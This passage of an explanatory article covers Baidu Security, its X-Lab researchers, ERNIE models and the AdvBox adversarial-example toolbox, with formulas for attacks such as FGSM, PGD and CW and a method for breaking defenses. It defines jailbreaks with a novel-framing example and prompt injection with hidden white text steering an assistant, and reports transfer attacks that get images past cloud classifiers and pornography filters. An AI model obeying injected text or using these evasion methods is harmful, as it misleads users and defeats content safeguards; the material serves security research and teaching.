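# Baidu Security: the AdvBox toolkits and the safety defenses around ERNIE

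## What is Baidu Security, and what does it protect?

Baidu is a Chinese internet company based in Beijing, founded in 2000 and best known for its search engine. Baidu Security is the part of the company that protects its services from attack and abuse and sells security products to other companies. In 2018, its researchers published AdvBox, an open-source toolbox for fooling neural networks. Since 2023, Baidu Security has also sold filters and tests for large language models, the kind of AI that writes a chatbot's answers. These products draw on its work with ERNIE, Baidu's own family of models.

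### Where the money comes from, and who goes after it

Baidu built its business on advertising, which appears beside search results and in the Baidu app's feed of articles and videos. In its results for 2025, Baidu (2026) reported revenue of 129.1 billion yuan (about $18.5 billion) and listed traditional advertising under "Legacy Business". Online marketing revenue continued to fall in the third quarter of 2026, to 11.9 billion yuan, 22% less than a year before. Its share of Baidu's general business fell from 62% to about 48%, according to the business newspaper 中国商报, in *百度核心AI新业务收入占比连续3个季度过半* (2026). AI products and services made up about 53%. The two shares overlap, apparently because Baidu counts its AI-based advertising products in both. Cloud infrastructure for AI grew fastest, by 94%.

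Baidu now earns about as much from AI as from advertising, but it is still a target for advertising fraud. Advertisers who pay for clicks or views lose money when no real person is behind them, and faking them is an organized trade. *广告反欺诈白皮书* (2017), a white paper by the Tencent data service 腾讯灯塔 and the advertising-measurement firms 秒针 and AdMaster, describes how the trade is structured. The companies at the top make the tools. They employ programmers, analysts who study models and ways to crack them, people who gather intelligence on anti-fraud measures, and sales staff. Agents resell the software, and operators at the bottom run it to produce false traffic, for a monthly fee or a cut that depends on volume. Baidu had no part in the paper, which covers mobile advertising in China generally, but a search company that sells advertisements faces the same trade.

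A thousand clicks from one account look suspicious, but they may not if these operators spread them across a thousand fake accounts. Operators can also use the accounts to post spam or copy a site's content in bulk. Malicious websites are a separate problem, because a search engine sends people to pages it does not control, and Baidu can lead a user to a site that imitates a bank. Chinese law also requires online platforms to stop the spread of banned material, which includes pornography, gambling and political speech, and companies that fail to do so risk penalties. Filtering speech is therefore a routine part of running a Chinese platform. It resembles catching fraudsters, because both require sorting enormous amounts of material automatically while people keep changing their wording or methods to get through.

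Baidu has to defend its robotaxi service, Apollo Go, as well as its website. By Baidu's count, Apollo Go gave 3.4 million fully driverless rides in the last quarter of 2025. The trade-news site Wccftech reported an attempt to steal the self-driving technology in *Gang of “Hackers-for-Hire” Tried to Steal Baidu’s Self-Driving Car Secrets*. Baidu responded by strengthening its security team, supporting a group of student hackers from Tsinghua University and cooperating with its rivals Tencent and Alibaba. A Baidu representative named Ma said of the rivals, "We're not enemies," and of what Ma called the underground industry, "they are the enemy."

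### The organization

Baidu Security existed by early 2013, when Thomas Lei Wang, a malware specialist who had worked for Websense, Trend Micro and Fortinet, joined it, according to a speaker's biography from the Black Hat security conference, Black Hat's *Thomas Lei Wang*. It is less clear when and how Baidu set it up. In those years Baidu also made security software for home users of Windows, including a free product. The testing organization AV-Comparatives added Baidu to its main series of tests in 2014, according to AV-Comparatives' *Baidu*.

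The researchers built their reputation by hacking systems and finding flaws in them. A 2016 press release, PR Newswire's *Baidu Blue-Lotus Finishes 2nd at DEFCON, Shows China's Strength in Network Security*, announced a second-place finish at DEF CON, the hackers' convention in Las Vegas. It also named two members of X-Lab, Huang Zheng and Li Kemeng, who had made Microsoft's list of the top hundred outside researchers finding flaws in its products. The release is promotional, but Microsoft chose the names on that list.

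X-Lab, the research laboratory whose staff wrote AdvBox, worked on more than AI. According to *Baidu X-Lab description*, which the GitHub user ymjing posted in 2019, the lab developed "core security capabilities" for all of Baidu's products. The projects it describes, including a version of the Linux operating system and a library for encrypted connections, are written in Rust, a programming language that prevents many of the memory errors attackers rely on. The lab's head at about that time was Tao Wei, Baidu's chief security scientist and a former associate professor at Peking University, according to the Hack In The Box conference's *Dr. Tao Wei Chief Security Scientist, Baidu*. Wei's interests included software analysis and mobile security, and a fuller biography in InfoconDB, a database of hacker conferences, adds machine learning (*Dr. Wei (Lenx) Tao*). Wei also helped defend Baidu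 against live attacks. Another member, Chenfu Bao, led a team that studied phones, connected devices and the core of Linux and turned the results into products, according to InfoconDB's *Chenfu Bao*.

Baidu also had an X-Team, whose relationship to X-Lab is unclear. Baidu placed Huang Zheng in X-Lab in 2016, but Black Hat's *Zheng Huang* lists him in 2019 as head of the "Baidu Security Lab X-Team". By then he had found many flaws in Microsoft's browsers, Chrome and Safari, had worked on detecting malicious web addresses, and was responsible for research on the security of self-driving cars. His teammate Yakun Zhang worked on browsers and AI after jobs at four other security companies, according to InfoconDB's *Yakun Zhang*. Speakers usually supply such biographies themselves. They are good evidence of what people worked on but not of who reported to whom, and those from 2019 don't show who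 runs Baidu Security in 2026.

They suggest a professional background in malware, browser flaws, operating systems and mobile devices. People with this training look for inputs that the designer did not expect. Baidu calls the staff who do this to its own systems the "blue team". English-speaking security professionals would call them the "red team" and use "blue team" for the defenders, so a literal translation from the Chinese reverses the meaning.

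Baidu's commercial risk-control service detects fake accounts, bots, bulk copying and fraud on an online service. Its cloud business also offers customers a scanner for their own websites. Baidu AI Cloud's *Security Risk Detection (SRD)* describes the scanner as a way to find common faults. One such fault is SQL injection, where an attacker types a database command into a box meant for something like a name, and the site runs it.

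### ERNIE, from chatbot to search engine

Baidu has used the name ERNIE (Wenxin in Chinese) for language models since 2019. Most people first encountered them through ERNIE Bot, a chatbot that Baidu presented in March 2023 and opened to the general public that August.

In June 2025 Baidu released the ERNIE 4.5 series, ten models of various sizes and designs, with open weights, so anyone may download the parameters and run the models without Baidu. In November 2025 it unveiled ERNIE 5.0, an "omni-modal" model built from the start to work with several kinds of material, such as text and images. An updated version came out in January 2026, and ERNIE 5.1 seems to date from 8 May, judging by the "0508" in the web address of its release post.

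In August 2026 Baidu's management said that ERNIE would return to the top tier of the industry, which is also an admission that it had dropped out. The technology news site TechNode, in *Baidu says ERNIE will return to AI's top tier* (2026), pointed out that this was a target and not an achievement. The newest generation arrived in November, in three steps:

- On 5 November Baidu published the weights of a raw model, which it described in *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026). It has 280 billion parameters, of which 14 billion are active for any one token (a word or piece of a word), and it learned from 33.5 trillion tokens. Baidu released it as it stood before post-training, the stage in which developers usually teach a model to follow instructions and to refuse some of them.
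- On 11 November came ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview, the first version with post-training. Customers could reach it through Qianfan, Baidu's platform for developers, as TechNode reported in *Baidu opens API access to ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview* (2026).
- On 24 November Baidu released the weights of the Preview model as well, according to TechNode's *Baidu opens ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview weights with million-token context* (2026).

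Baidu has renamed its Ernie Bot chatbot. The company now calls it ERNIE Assistant in its English-language results, and put its monthly users at 202 million in December 2025. Its Chinese name is 文心助手 (Wenxin Assistant), as used in a rather admiring article by the news site 环球网, *百度卡位AI入口 文心助手率先跑出四倍增速* (2026). Baidu also has a separate Wenxin App, to which it added group chats with several AI participants in January 2026, as reported in GMT8 Press' *The "Multi-Person Multi-Agent" group chat function in the App* (2026). KrASIA's *Baidu integrates AI into search as rivals pursue superapp ambitions*, from early 2026, still uses the name "Ernie Bot" for the chatbot, which opens from a button at the bottom of the Baidu app.

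Baidu has put its chatbot inside its main app and its search engine, so people come across it without looking for it. The app had 604 million monthly users in September 2026, down from 708 million a year earlier, according to 中国商报. A search engine can remove a bad page that someone else wrote from its results, but a chatbot writes a new answer each time, and any fault in that answer comes from Baidu's own product.

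### Four ways for a model to go wrong

An **adversarial example** is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. X-Lab's researchers made one that a person can wear, a "Stealth T-shirt" with a printed pattern, and showed it at DEF CON China in 2019 (Goodman, Hao and colleagues, 2020, *Advbox*). Object-detection software normally draws a green box around each person in a camera's view, but it drew none around the man wearing the shirt, even though anyone in the room could see him.

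A **jailbreak** is a prompt that gets a model to produce what its developer meant it to refuse. For example, a chatbot might refuse to explain how to open a neighbor's front door without a key. The user then asks for a scene from a novel in which a burglar teaches an apprentice how to do it, with every step correct. If the chatbot writes the scene, the user gets the instructions it had refused to give.

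In a **prompt injection** attack, someone places instructions in material that a model will read. For example, a user asks an assistant to summarize a web page of recipes, where the page's owner has hidden a line of white text on a white background telling any AI system to recommend a certain brand of pan. The assistant recommends the pan, and the user, who never saw the line, takes this for honest advice. The name recalls SQL injection, and the weakness is similar because the system carries out text as a command when it should only have processed it. The user is usually the victim of a prompt injection, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker.

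**Content compliance** means keeping a model's output within what Chinese law and regulators allow. It matters even when nobody is attacking the model. For example, a student working on a history essay might ask what happened in Beijing in June 1989. An accurate answer would not harm the student, but it would get the company into trouble in China, so the developer has to make sure the chatbot does not give it.

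Adversarial examples and jailbreaks are easy to confuse because both use a model's normal input to get a bad result, but the fault is different. The camera software makes a factual error when it fails to detect a man standing in front of it, whereas the chatbot that writes the burglar's lesson gives a correct answer that it should have withheld. The two therefore have to be tested differently. With a doctored photograph, a tester can check the model's label against the truth and measure how far the picture differs from the original, for instance by counting the changed pixels. A jailbreak can be one sentence or ten pages long and doesn't need to be inconspicuous, and somebody has to judge whether the developer meant to withhold the answer. That judgment depends on the developer's rules, which for a Chinese developer are partly set by the state.

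The two overlap because researchers have adapted the automatic search methods that produce adversarial images to find strings of characters that make a chatbot comply when added to a request. Experience with adversarial images, including work on T-shirts and cameras, is therefore somewhat useful against jailbreaks, but it does not determine what a chatbot should refuse.

Chinese has one word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security". English-speaking AI researchers mostly distinguish the two. They use "security" for protecting a system against attackers and "safety" for making sure the system does no harm, whether or not anyone is attacking it. Baidu Security's Chinese name, 百度安全, could equally well be translated as "Baidu Safety", and a Chinese text about the *anquan* of large models might cover stolen data, banned speech or AI systems that escape human control. Translators have to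 choose one English word, which can make a company look more concerned with one of these dangers than it is. The dangers a text discusses are a more reliable guide to what it means by *anquan*.

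## How does AdvBox make adversarial examples and defend against them?

To make an adversarial example, an attacker searches among pictures very close to the original for one that the neural network mislabels. AdvBox contains several search methods and a few defenses meant to make the search harder. A separate benchmark, Perceptron, measures how much disturbance a network can withstand.

### A wrong label within a fixed distance

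In the notation of Goodman and colleagues, F is the network, which takes an image and returns one of k labels. O is the original image, which F labels correctly. The attacker wants an altered image, ADV, that meets two conditions:

$$F(ADV) \neq F(O) \qquad \text{and} \qquad D(ADV, O) < \epsilon$$

D measures the distance between two images, and ε (epsilon) is the maximum distance allowed. Without this limit, an attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, and the new label would be correct. The limit approximates the requirement that a person should still see the cat. Any wrong label counts as a success here. In a "targeted" attack, the attacker chooses the wrong label beforehand, which makes the attack harder.

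A computer stores a color image as a long list of numbers, three for each pixel, so D can be an ordinary mathematical norm. If $x_i$ is the change to the i-th number in the list, the size of the whole alteration is

$$\|x\|_p = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} |x_i|^p\right)^{1/p}$$

Setting p to 2 gives $l_2$, the straight-line distance. As p grows without bound, the formula approaches $l_\infty$, the largest change to any single number. The measure $l_0$ counts how many pixels changed, regardless of the size of each change.

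The choice of distance affects which changes count as small. Suppose an attacker changes four pixels in a black-and-white image by 0.1 each, on a scale from 0 to 1. Then $l_0$ is 4, $l_2$ is 0.2 and $l_\infty$ is 0.1. Changing one pixel by 0.2 gives the same $l_2$, but $l_0$ falls to 1 and $l_\infty$ doubles. A limit on $l_0$ therefore allows obvious changes to a few pixels, while a limit on $l_\infty$ allows faint changes to every pixel. None of the three is a good measure of what people notice. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel makes no visible difference, but it can make all three distances large.

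The same idea gives a measure of how robust a network is. In *Foolbox*, Rauber, Brendel and Bethge (2017) define robustness as the size of the smallest alteration that fools the network, averaged over many images. They warn that the true minimum is close to impossible to find in practice, so a failed attack may only mean that the search was poor. They recommend running as many attacks as possible and keeping the smallest alteration found.

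### How the toolbox fits together

Goodman and colleagues based AdversarialBox, the attack component of AdvBox, on the first version of Foolbox, a toolbox from the University of Tübingen. Foolbox has separate modules for models, success criteria, distances, attacks and results. The AdvBox paper describes three classes, or building blocks of code, that do the same work.

The model class wraps a network so that an attack can get its prediction for an image and the gradient, which gives, for every number in the image, how fast the network's error would grow if that number went up slightly. The commands for computing these differ between frameworks such as Google's TensorFlow, Facebook's PyTorch and Baidu's PaddlePaddle. The model class hides the differences, so the same attack can run on networks built in any of these frameworks.

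The attack class contains the search methods. Some tune their own settings, for instance by trying larger and larger steps until one works, so the user doesn't have to guess them. The adversary class holds the original image, any target label, and the result. It also checks whether the attack has succeeded, which by default means the network's label is wrong.

All this assumes a white-box attack, since the gradient comes from inside the model. For black-box attacks, the page that Goodman and colleagues published with version 0.4 in December 2018 offers a tool that requires no programming. The user makes a model available at a web address with Oracle's GraphPipe and types one command. The tool then runs a "local search", in which it makes extreme changes to individual pixels, measures how the probability of the correct label changes, and alters the five most sensitive pixels. In the next round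 it searches near those pixels for others, and it stops after 200 rounds if the attack has not succeeded.

The page prints the log of one such run against SqueezeNet, a small image classifier. In the fourth round, the label for a picture of a mug changed from number 504, a coffee mug, to number 463, a bucket. The whole attack took 100 seconds. The score for "bucket" was only about 0.0013, barely above the 0.001 that each label would get if the model split its confidence evenly among a thousand labels. Either the model was almost undecided or the tool had pushed the scores closer together, so the run shows that the tool works but gives little evidence of how easily a confident model can be fooled.

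### The six attacks

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the simplest of the six attacks in the paper. It moves every number in the image by the same small amount, in whichever direction increases the network's error:

$$x_{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x, y)\right)$$

Here L is the loss, which measures how wrong the network is about the true label y, and $\nabla_x L$ is its gradient. The sign function keeps only the plus or minus sign of each entry in the gradient.

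A model with three inputs is enough to see it work. It multiplies the inputs by the weights 2, −1 and 1, adds the results together and subtracts 0.5. A positive score means "cat" and a negative one "not cat". For the input (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) the score is 0.2, so the model answers "cat". To lower the score, the attacker moves each input by 0.1 against the sign of its weight:

| Weight | Input before | Contribution | Input after | Contribution |
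|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| −1 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Bias | | −0.5 | | −0.5 |
| Score | | 0.2 | | −0.2 |

The label flipped, although no input changed by more than 0.1. Each change lowered the score, so together they reduced it by 0.4, which is 0.1 times the sum of the weights with their signs removed (2 + 1 + 1).

An image has far more inputs to change. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for classifiers, consists of 150,528 numbers. Suppose each has a weight of only 0.01, positive or negative, and the attacker changes each number by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file. One change moves the score by about 0.00004, but together they move it by 5.9 if they all push the same way. Random noise of the same strength would typically move it by about 0.015, because about half the changes would push the opposite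 way. This is why a network can classify a grainy photograph correctly and still misclassify an image altered by a pattern too faint to see.

Real networks are not simple weighted sums. Close to any given image, however, the loss behaves roughly like one, with the entries of the gradient as weights. The further FGSM steps from the original, the less accurate this approximation becomes. The basic iterative method (BIM) therefore takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does the same with an explicit rule for staying within the limit:

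$$x_{k+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\left(x_k + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x_k, y)\right)\right)$$

α is the size of one step, and Π pulls back any number that has strayed more than ε from its original value. With a limit of 0.1, for example, a number that started at 0.5 and has drifted to 0.36 goes back to 0.4. BIM usually clips its results in much the same way. The practical difference is that PGD normally starts from a random point inside the permitted region, so a user can run it several times and keep the best result.

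DeepFool searches for the smallest change that makes the network mislabel an image. At each step it treats the network as linear, estimates how far the image is from the boundary of every other label, and moves the image toward the nearest boundary. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) tries to change as few pixels as possible. It scores every pixel by how strongly changing it could push the image toward a chosen wrong label, changes the highest-scoring pixel, and repeats.

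The attack of Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner (CW) turns the two conditions of the original problem into one quantity to minimize:

$$\min_{\delta} \; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot g(x+\delta), \qquad g(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\right)$$

δ is the alteration, t is the label that the attacker wants, and $Z_i$ is the network's raw score for label i. The first term keeps the alteration small. The second penalizes the attacker as long as some other label outscores t, and κ sets the margin by which t has to win. The constant c balances the two terms. If it is too low, the attack prefers to leave the image alone, and if it is too high, the alteration becomes needlessly large. The attack therefore repeats the whole search with different values of c, which makes it slow.

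These methods date from 2014 to 2017, and only some remain competitive. *AttackBench*, a 2025 paper by Cinà, Rony and colleagues, compared 102 attack implementations from six libraries and from the inventors' own code. It allowed each attack 2,000 passes through the model per image and scored it by how close it came to the smallest alterations that any attack had found. A score of 100% means that no other attack did better on any image. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs, with $l_\infty$ as the measure, the best versions of BIM and PGD scored 94.6% and 93.2%. FGSM scored 62.9%, CW 62.5% and DeepFool 46.8%, all among the worst five. FGSM is still useful as a quick check because it needs only a few passes.

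An attack's implementation matters as much as its method. One later refinement of PGD scored 90.9% in its inventors' version and 26% in another library's version, mainly because that library restarted the search five times and used up its allowance. AdvBox was not among the six libraries tested, so its versions have no score. A developer who attacks a model with AdvBox and fails cannot tell from the published evidence whether the model is strong or the attack is weak.

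### The six defenses, and what was left of them

Feature squeezing and spatial smoothing clean up a picture before the network processes it. Feature squeezing rounds colors to fewer levels. With 16 levels instead of the usual 256, neighboring levels are 17 units apart, so rounding usually removes a change of two or three units. The sample code on the 2018 page sets the depth to 8 bits, which is 256 levels, so it leaves an ordinary image unchanged. Spatial smoothing replaces each pixel with the median value in its neighborhood, which removes isolated dots like those JSMA produces.

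Label smoothing and Gaussian augmentation change how the network learns. With label smoothing, the developer trains it to be, say, 90% sure of the right answer instead of 100%, which discourages overconfidence. Gaussian augmentation adds copies of the training pictures, altered with random noise, to the training set. The arithmetic above suggests that training on noise prepares the network poorly for a pattern in which every change pushes the same way, because random changes mostly cancel out.

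Thermometer encoding replaces each number with a row of ones and zeros, like the column in a thermometer. With ten levels, 0.32 and 0.34 both become 1110000000, while 0.41 becomes 1111000000. Most small changes to the number have no effect and the rest cause a sudden jump, so an attacker has no gradient to follow.

Adversarial training takes the most direct approach. The developer attacks the network during training and teaches it the right answer for the altered pictures:

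$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon} L(x+\delta, y; \theta)\right]$$

θ stands for the network's weights. The inner part of the formula is the attacker, who looks for the worst alteration within the limit, and the outer part is the developer, who adjusts the weights to reduce the damage. PGD usually plays the attacker. Training becomes much more expensive, because every step now contains an attack of many steps.

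A model still has adversarial examples after a defense takes away its gradient. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses accepted that year at a leading machine-learning conference, all of which were supposed to withstand an attacker with full access to the model. Seven depended on gradients that were missing, wrong or random. The paper's attacks broke six of those completely and one partly.

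One of their methods is almost embarrassingly simple. Many defenses have the form f(g(x)), where g cleans the picture and f is the original network. Since g is supposed to leave the picture looking the same, g(x) is close to x. The attacker runs the picture through the real defense to get the network's answer, but pretends that g did nothing when working out which way to step next:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

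Each step is slightly inaccurate, but the errors matter little over many steps. When g changes the form of the data, as thermometer encoding does, the attacker uses a smooth approximation of g for the same purpose.

When Athalye and colleagues allowed changes of up to 0.031 to each pixel value on CIFAR-10, a network with thermometer encoding alone got 0% of the pictures right, and one with adversarial training alone got 47% right. The inventors of thermometer encoding had recommended combining the two. Feature squeezing and spatial smoothing also return a picture close to the original, so the same trick should work on them. This is an inference rather than a measurement, because the nine papers did not include the one that introduced these two defenses.

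In 2020, Goodman and colleagues still listed thermometer encoding among AdvBox's defenses, with no warning that it had been broken. A research toolbox has some reason to include weak defenses, since researchers can test new attacks on them, but a developer who wants to protect a product could easily take the list as a set of recommendations. The paper does single out adversarial training as the usual baseline. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) supports that choice, having found that adversarially trained models were still the most robust, even against some kinds of attack that their training had not covered. Athalye and colleagues had earlier described the protection against attacks using other distance measures as limited. They also noted that adversarial training was hard to apply to ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. It has since become more practical there,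 and three of the four ImageNet models in AttackBench were trained this way.

Jamal Atif, a professor at Université Paris-Dauphine, told VentureBeat for its report on the AdvBox paper that networks defended this way had reached at most 45% accuracy. "We just do not have a powerful defense strategy," he said.

### Perceptron and the rest of the family

Perceptron tests for errors caused by attackers and by ordinary conditions, such as rain, a shaking hand or a dim street, that can make a camera misread a scene. The stated scope of its documentation, the Perceptron Robustness Benchmark, includes both "safety and security properties", two ideas that the Chinese word *anquan* combines. The documentation lists random noise, for instance, under *Safety Metrics*.

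The noise test adds noise to a picture step by step until the network mislabels it. The score is the amount of noise at that point, and a higher score means a more robust network. The blur, brightness, contrast and rotation tests work the same way, and the CW attack tests the network against a deliberate attacker. The AdvBox paper also mentions bad weather, but Perceptron Robustness Benchmark's *Summary* lists no weather test.

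Perceptron can also test models other than classifiers. An object detector, like the one that missed the man in the T-shirt, does not give a picture a single label, so an attack on it needs a different definition of success. One of Perceptron's criteria is that an object disappears from the results. The Perceptron Robustness Benchmark includes a worked example of an attack on a detector called YOLOv3, using a photograph of a car. Other criteria are specific to commercial image filters. Baidu's pornography filter, for example, fails if an altered picture scores higher for "normal" than for "porn".

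Perceptron's most ambitious feature returns, for some changes to a picture, either a range within which the label provably stays the same or a counterexample. In its rotation example, a picture turned by less than the stated angle will keep its label, which no number of failed attacks could prove.

The plan to rank networks this way made little progress. Perceptron Robustness Benchmark's *Leaderboard* has two charts, one for speckled noise and one for rotation, followed by the words "Coming Soon". Support for Baidu's PaddlePaddle was still "in progress". The code was last changed in August 2022, according to Ecosyste.ms' *perceptron-benchmark*. Researchers settled on a different leaderboard, RobustBench, which ranks more than 120 models against a standard set of attacks and lets outsiders submit better ones.

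The AdvBox family includes several smaller projects. AdvSDK is a light version of the attack tools for PaddlePaddle. AdvPoison uses images of handwritten digits to demonstrate data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with a model's training data. AdvDetect is supposed to find adversarial examples in large amounts of data, but a review of AdvBox on Edwin Wenink's website found that AdvDetect's home page was an empty file. The rest are demonstrations: the T-shirt, an attack on face recognition, and a service for detecting faked faces.

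### A table of ticks

Goodman and colleagues compare AdvBox with four other toolkits in a table of ten features. The others are Foolbox, CleverHans (one of the earliest), IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) and DEEPSEC (from academic researchers). Only AdvBox is marked as supporting three of the features: PaddlePaddle, attacks on cloud services, and real attack scenarios.

*Machine Learning in Python* (2020), a survey that made its own comparison, supports the PaddlePaddle tick: it also found that only AdvBox supported Baidu's framework. The tick for cloud services is less clear-cut, because Foolbox already had attacks that need only a model's final answer, and a programmer could aim them at a cloud service with a little extra code. AdvBox's advantage was that its developers had already written and tried that code. *BlackboxBench* (2023) repeats the claim about cloud services almost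 word for word from the AdvBox paper, so it adds little independent support.

Two of the table's ticks for AdvBox's competitors look wrong. The table credits all five toolkits with PyTorch support, but the survey lists none for CleverHans, and the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) describes it as a TensorFlow program. Goodman and colleagues may have counted PyTorch models that a user first converts. The table also credits all five with defenses, whereas *AdvSecureNet* (2024), which introduces a rival toolkit, states that Foolbox has none. These errors suggest that nobody checked the table very carefully, not that anyone rigged it, since both favor AdvBox's competitors. The survey also lists CleverHans as supporting another framework, MXNet, which is hard to reconcile with a program written for TensorFlow.

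A bigger problem is that a tick doesn't show how many methods a toolkit has. AdvBox and Foolbox each get one for "adversarial attack", though AdvBox has six methods and Foolbox had more than fifteen by Rauber and colleagues' 2017 count. In the survey's list of named attacks, ART has several that AdvBox lacks, including adversarial patches (printed patterns that an attacker places in a scene) and attacks that move or rotate the picture.

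It is unclear how many attacks AdvBox includes. The 2018 page lists eight white-box attacks, including an early method called L-BFGS but not PGD. The 2020 paper lists six, including PGD but not L-BFGS, and the survey found no L-BFGS in version 0.4.1. The confusion likely arises because, according to a review on Wenink's website, it takes "some effort" to find in the code all the attacks mentioned on the home page. The review also calls AdvBox's documentation incomplete and recommends Foolbox as more comprehensive, though it credits AdvBox with a wide range of tutorials.

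### Who still maintains it?

Goodman and colleagues' GitHub repository dates from August 2018, and its code last changed on 15 February 2023. Ecosyste.ms counts 351 changes, 300 of them made by a single contributor under the name "maidou". Colleagues and outsiders also proposed changes, but more than half of the 63 proposals came from a bot that points out outdated components.

AdvBox's installation file still requires TensorFlow 1.10.1, a version from 2018, and several packages that serve only to bring Python 3 features to Python 2, although the project's front page lists support for Python 3. Anyone who wants to use AdvBox in 2026 will probably have to repair it first. About 1,400 GitHub users have bookmarked the project, which reflects past interest more than present use.

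Developers kept updating other toolkits. ART's latest release, version 1.20.1, came out in July 2025, and pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* lists 1.9 million downloads, with almost 28,000 in the latest month. IBM gave ART to the Linux Foundation, so it no longer depends on one company. It also covers more kinds of attack, such as stealing a model by querying it or extracting private facts about its training data, according to IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*. Foolbox's developers rewrote it from scratch for version 3, abandoning the design on which AdvBox is based. New libraries such as SecML-Torch have also appeared. *AdvSecureNet* discussed six notable toolkits in a 2024 review that did not include AdvBox.

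Baidu may still use a private version of AdvBox. The 2018 page describes the toolbox as widely used at the company, although outsiders cannot check this claim. A company can also keep working with code long after it stops publishing changes.

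## What did Baidu's researchers manage to fool?

Between 2018 and 2020, X-Lab's researchers attacked commercial image-recognition services, text classifiers, face recognition and the kind of vision software that self-driving cars use. They measured high success rates with digital files, but when they put real objects in front of a camera, they published pictures without success rates.

Several targets resemble parts of Baidu's own business, which includes cloud services, image moderation and robotaxis. But the commercial services the researchers named as targets all belonged to other companies.

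### A hundred cats

Goodman and Wei (2019), in *Cloud-based Image Classification Service Is Not Robust To Simple Transformations*, tried attacks that require no knowledge of machine learning. They altered 100 photographs of cats and sent them to the image classifiers of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the AI company Clarifai. The attacks were black-box, meaning the researchers saw only the answers any customer would get. They counted an attack as successful if the top label was no longer "cat".

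They used four simple alterations: covering the picture with random noise, sprinkling it with specks, rotating it by 45 to 180 degrees, and reducing it to a single color or to gray. They also invented "image fusion", which blends the cat with a second picture full of fine detail:

$$ADV = \alpha \cdot O + (1-\alpha) \cdot B$$

O is the cat picture, B is the other picture, and α is the cat picture's share of the result. The success rates below are apparently for the most damaging settings.

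| Service | Cats labeled correctly before the attack | Success of simple alterations | Success of image fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 99 of 100 | 54% | 98% |
| Google | 97 of 100 | 98% | 98% |
| Microsoft | 58 of 100 | 100% | 100% |
| Clarifai | 97 of 100 | 98% | 98% |

The 100% success rate against Microsoft's service is less impressive than it looks, because Goodman and Wei seem to have counted 42 cat pictures that the service mislabeled before anyone altered them. They guessed that Amazon's service did better because it cleans up pictures before classifying them.

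Image fusion worked almost every time when α was between 0.1 and 0.2, though at those values at least four fifths of the picture comes from B. Goodman and Wei say that a person can still make out the cat, but a service that names something in B instead is not clearly wrong. All these alterations are also easy to see, while the usual definition of an adversarial example calls for changes that people hardly notice. Visible changes matter little to someone trying to get a banned picture past a filter, because people only need to recognize what it shows.

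Since the researchers could not retrain the companies' models, they tested defenses on their own network, which sorted pictures into cats and three kinds of fish. They added rotated and grayscale pictures to its training data and filtered out noise before classification. Accuracy rose from 50% to 95% on pictures with specks and to 80% against the other simple alterations. Against image fusion, it rose only to 40%, from the 25% that random guessing among four animals would give.

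The four companies could have added similar defenses at any time without telling their customers, so the success rates apply to the services as they were in 2019.

### Attacking a stand-in

An attacker who cannot see a model's gradient can estimate it by sending the model many slightly different pictures. One such attack, which X-Lab's researchers cite as a comparison, succeeded 95.5% of the time but needed an average of 104,342 queries per image. The researchers instead relied on transferability, building a substitute model and attacking that. Liu (2019) presented the method at DEF CON China under the title *Transferability of Adversarial Examples to Attack Cloud-based Image Classifier Service*, and Goodman (2020) described it in a paper with the same title. Both are Liu Yan, then head of X-Lab's AI security team, who publishes in English as Dou Goodman.

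The attacker first sends the pictures to the cloud service and records its labels. The next step is to take ResNet-152, a freely available image classifier, and retrain only its last layer to reproduce those labels, in this case "cat" or "not cat". The attacker then runs a version of PGD, the many-step attack in AdvBox, against this substitute, using the following loss:

$$L = L_{class} + \beta \cdot \|\phi(ADV) - \phi(O)\|_2$$

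The first term concerns the label. In the second, φ is the output of the network's last convolutional layer, which responds to features such as eyes and noses, and β sets the term's weight. Goodman assumed that commercial services were built on the same public networks. If so, a picture that disrupts these features in the substitute should also disrupt them in the service.

On the same four services, again with 100 cat pictures, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time with two queries per image, though elsewhere the paper gives the figure as "almost 90%". An alternative method, attacking several public networks at once, did much worse. *Attacking and Defending Machine Learning Applications of Public Cloud* (Hao, 2020) puts its success rate below 50% against Amazon, Google and Clarifai. Hao attributes this to the services resizing and cropping pictures before classifying them, which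 spoils carefully tuned alterations.

The attack needed few queries partly because the task was narrow. The attacker trains the substitute on the same pictures they will alter, and the substitute only has to learn one distinction. The attack also only removes the correct label, without letting the attacker choose the new one.

### Pornography filters, including Baidu's

Spammers advertise illegal sites by putting web addresses on pornographic pictures. Image moderation systems can catch these pictures by recognizing the pornography or by reading the address. In *Enhancing Cross-task Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction*, Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019) looked for an alteration that would defeat both checks at once.

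Their method measures how much the output values of a middle layer in a public network vary, using the standard deviation. It then alters the picture step by step to make those values more alike, much as lowering a photograph's contrast makes objects harder to tell apart. It doesn't use labels, and it can't change any color value by more than 16 on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

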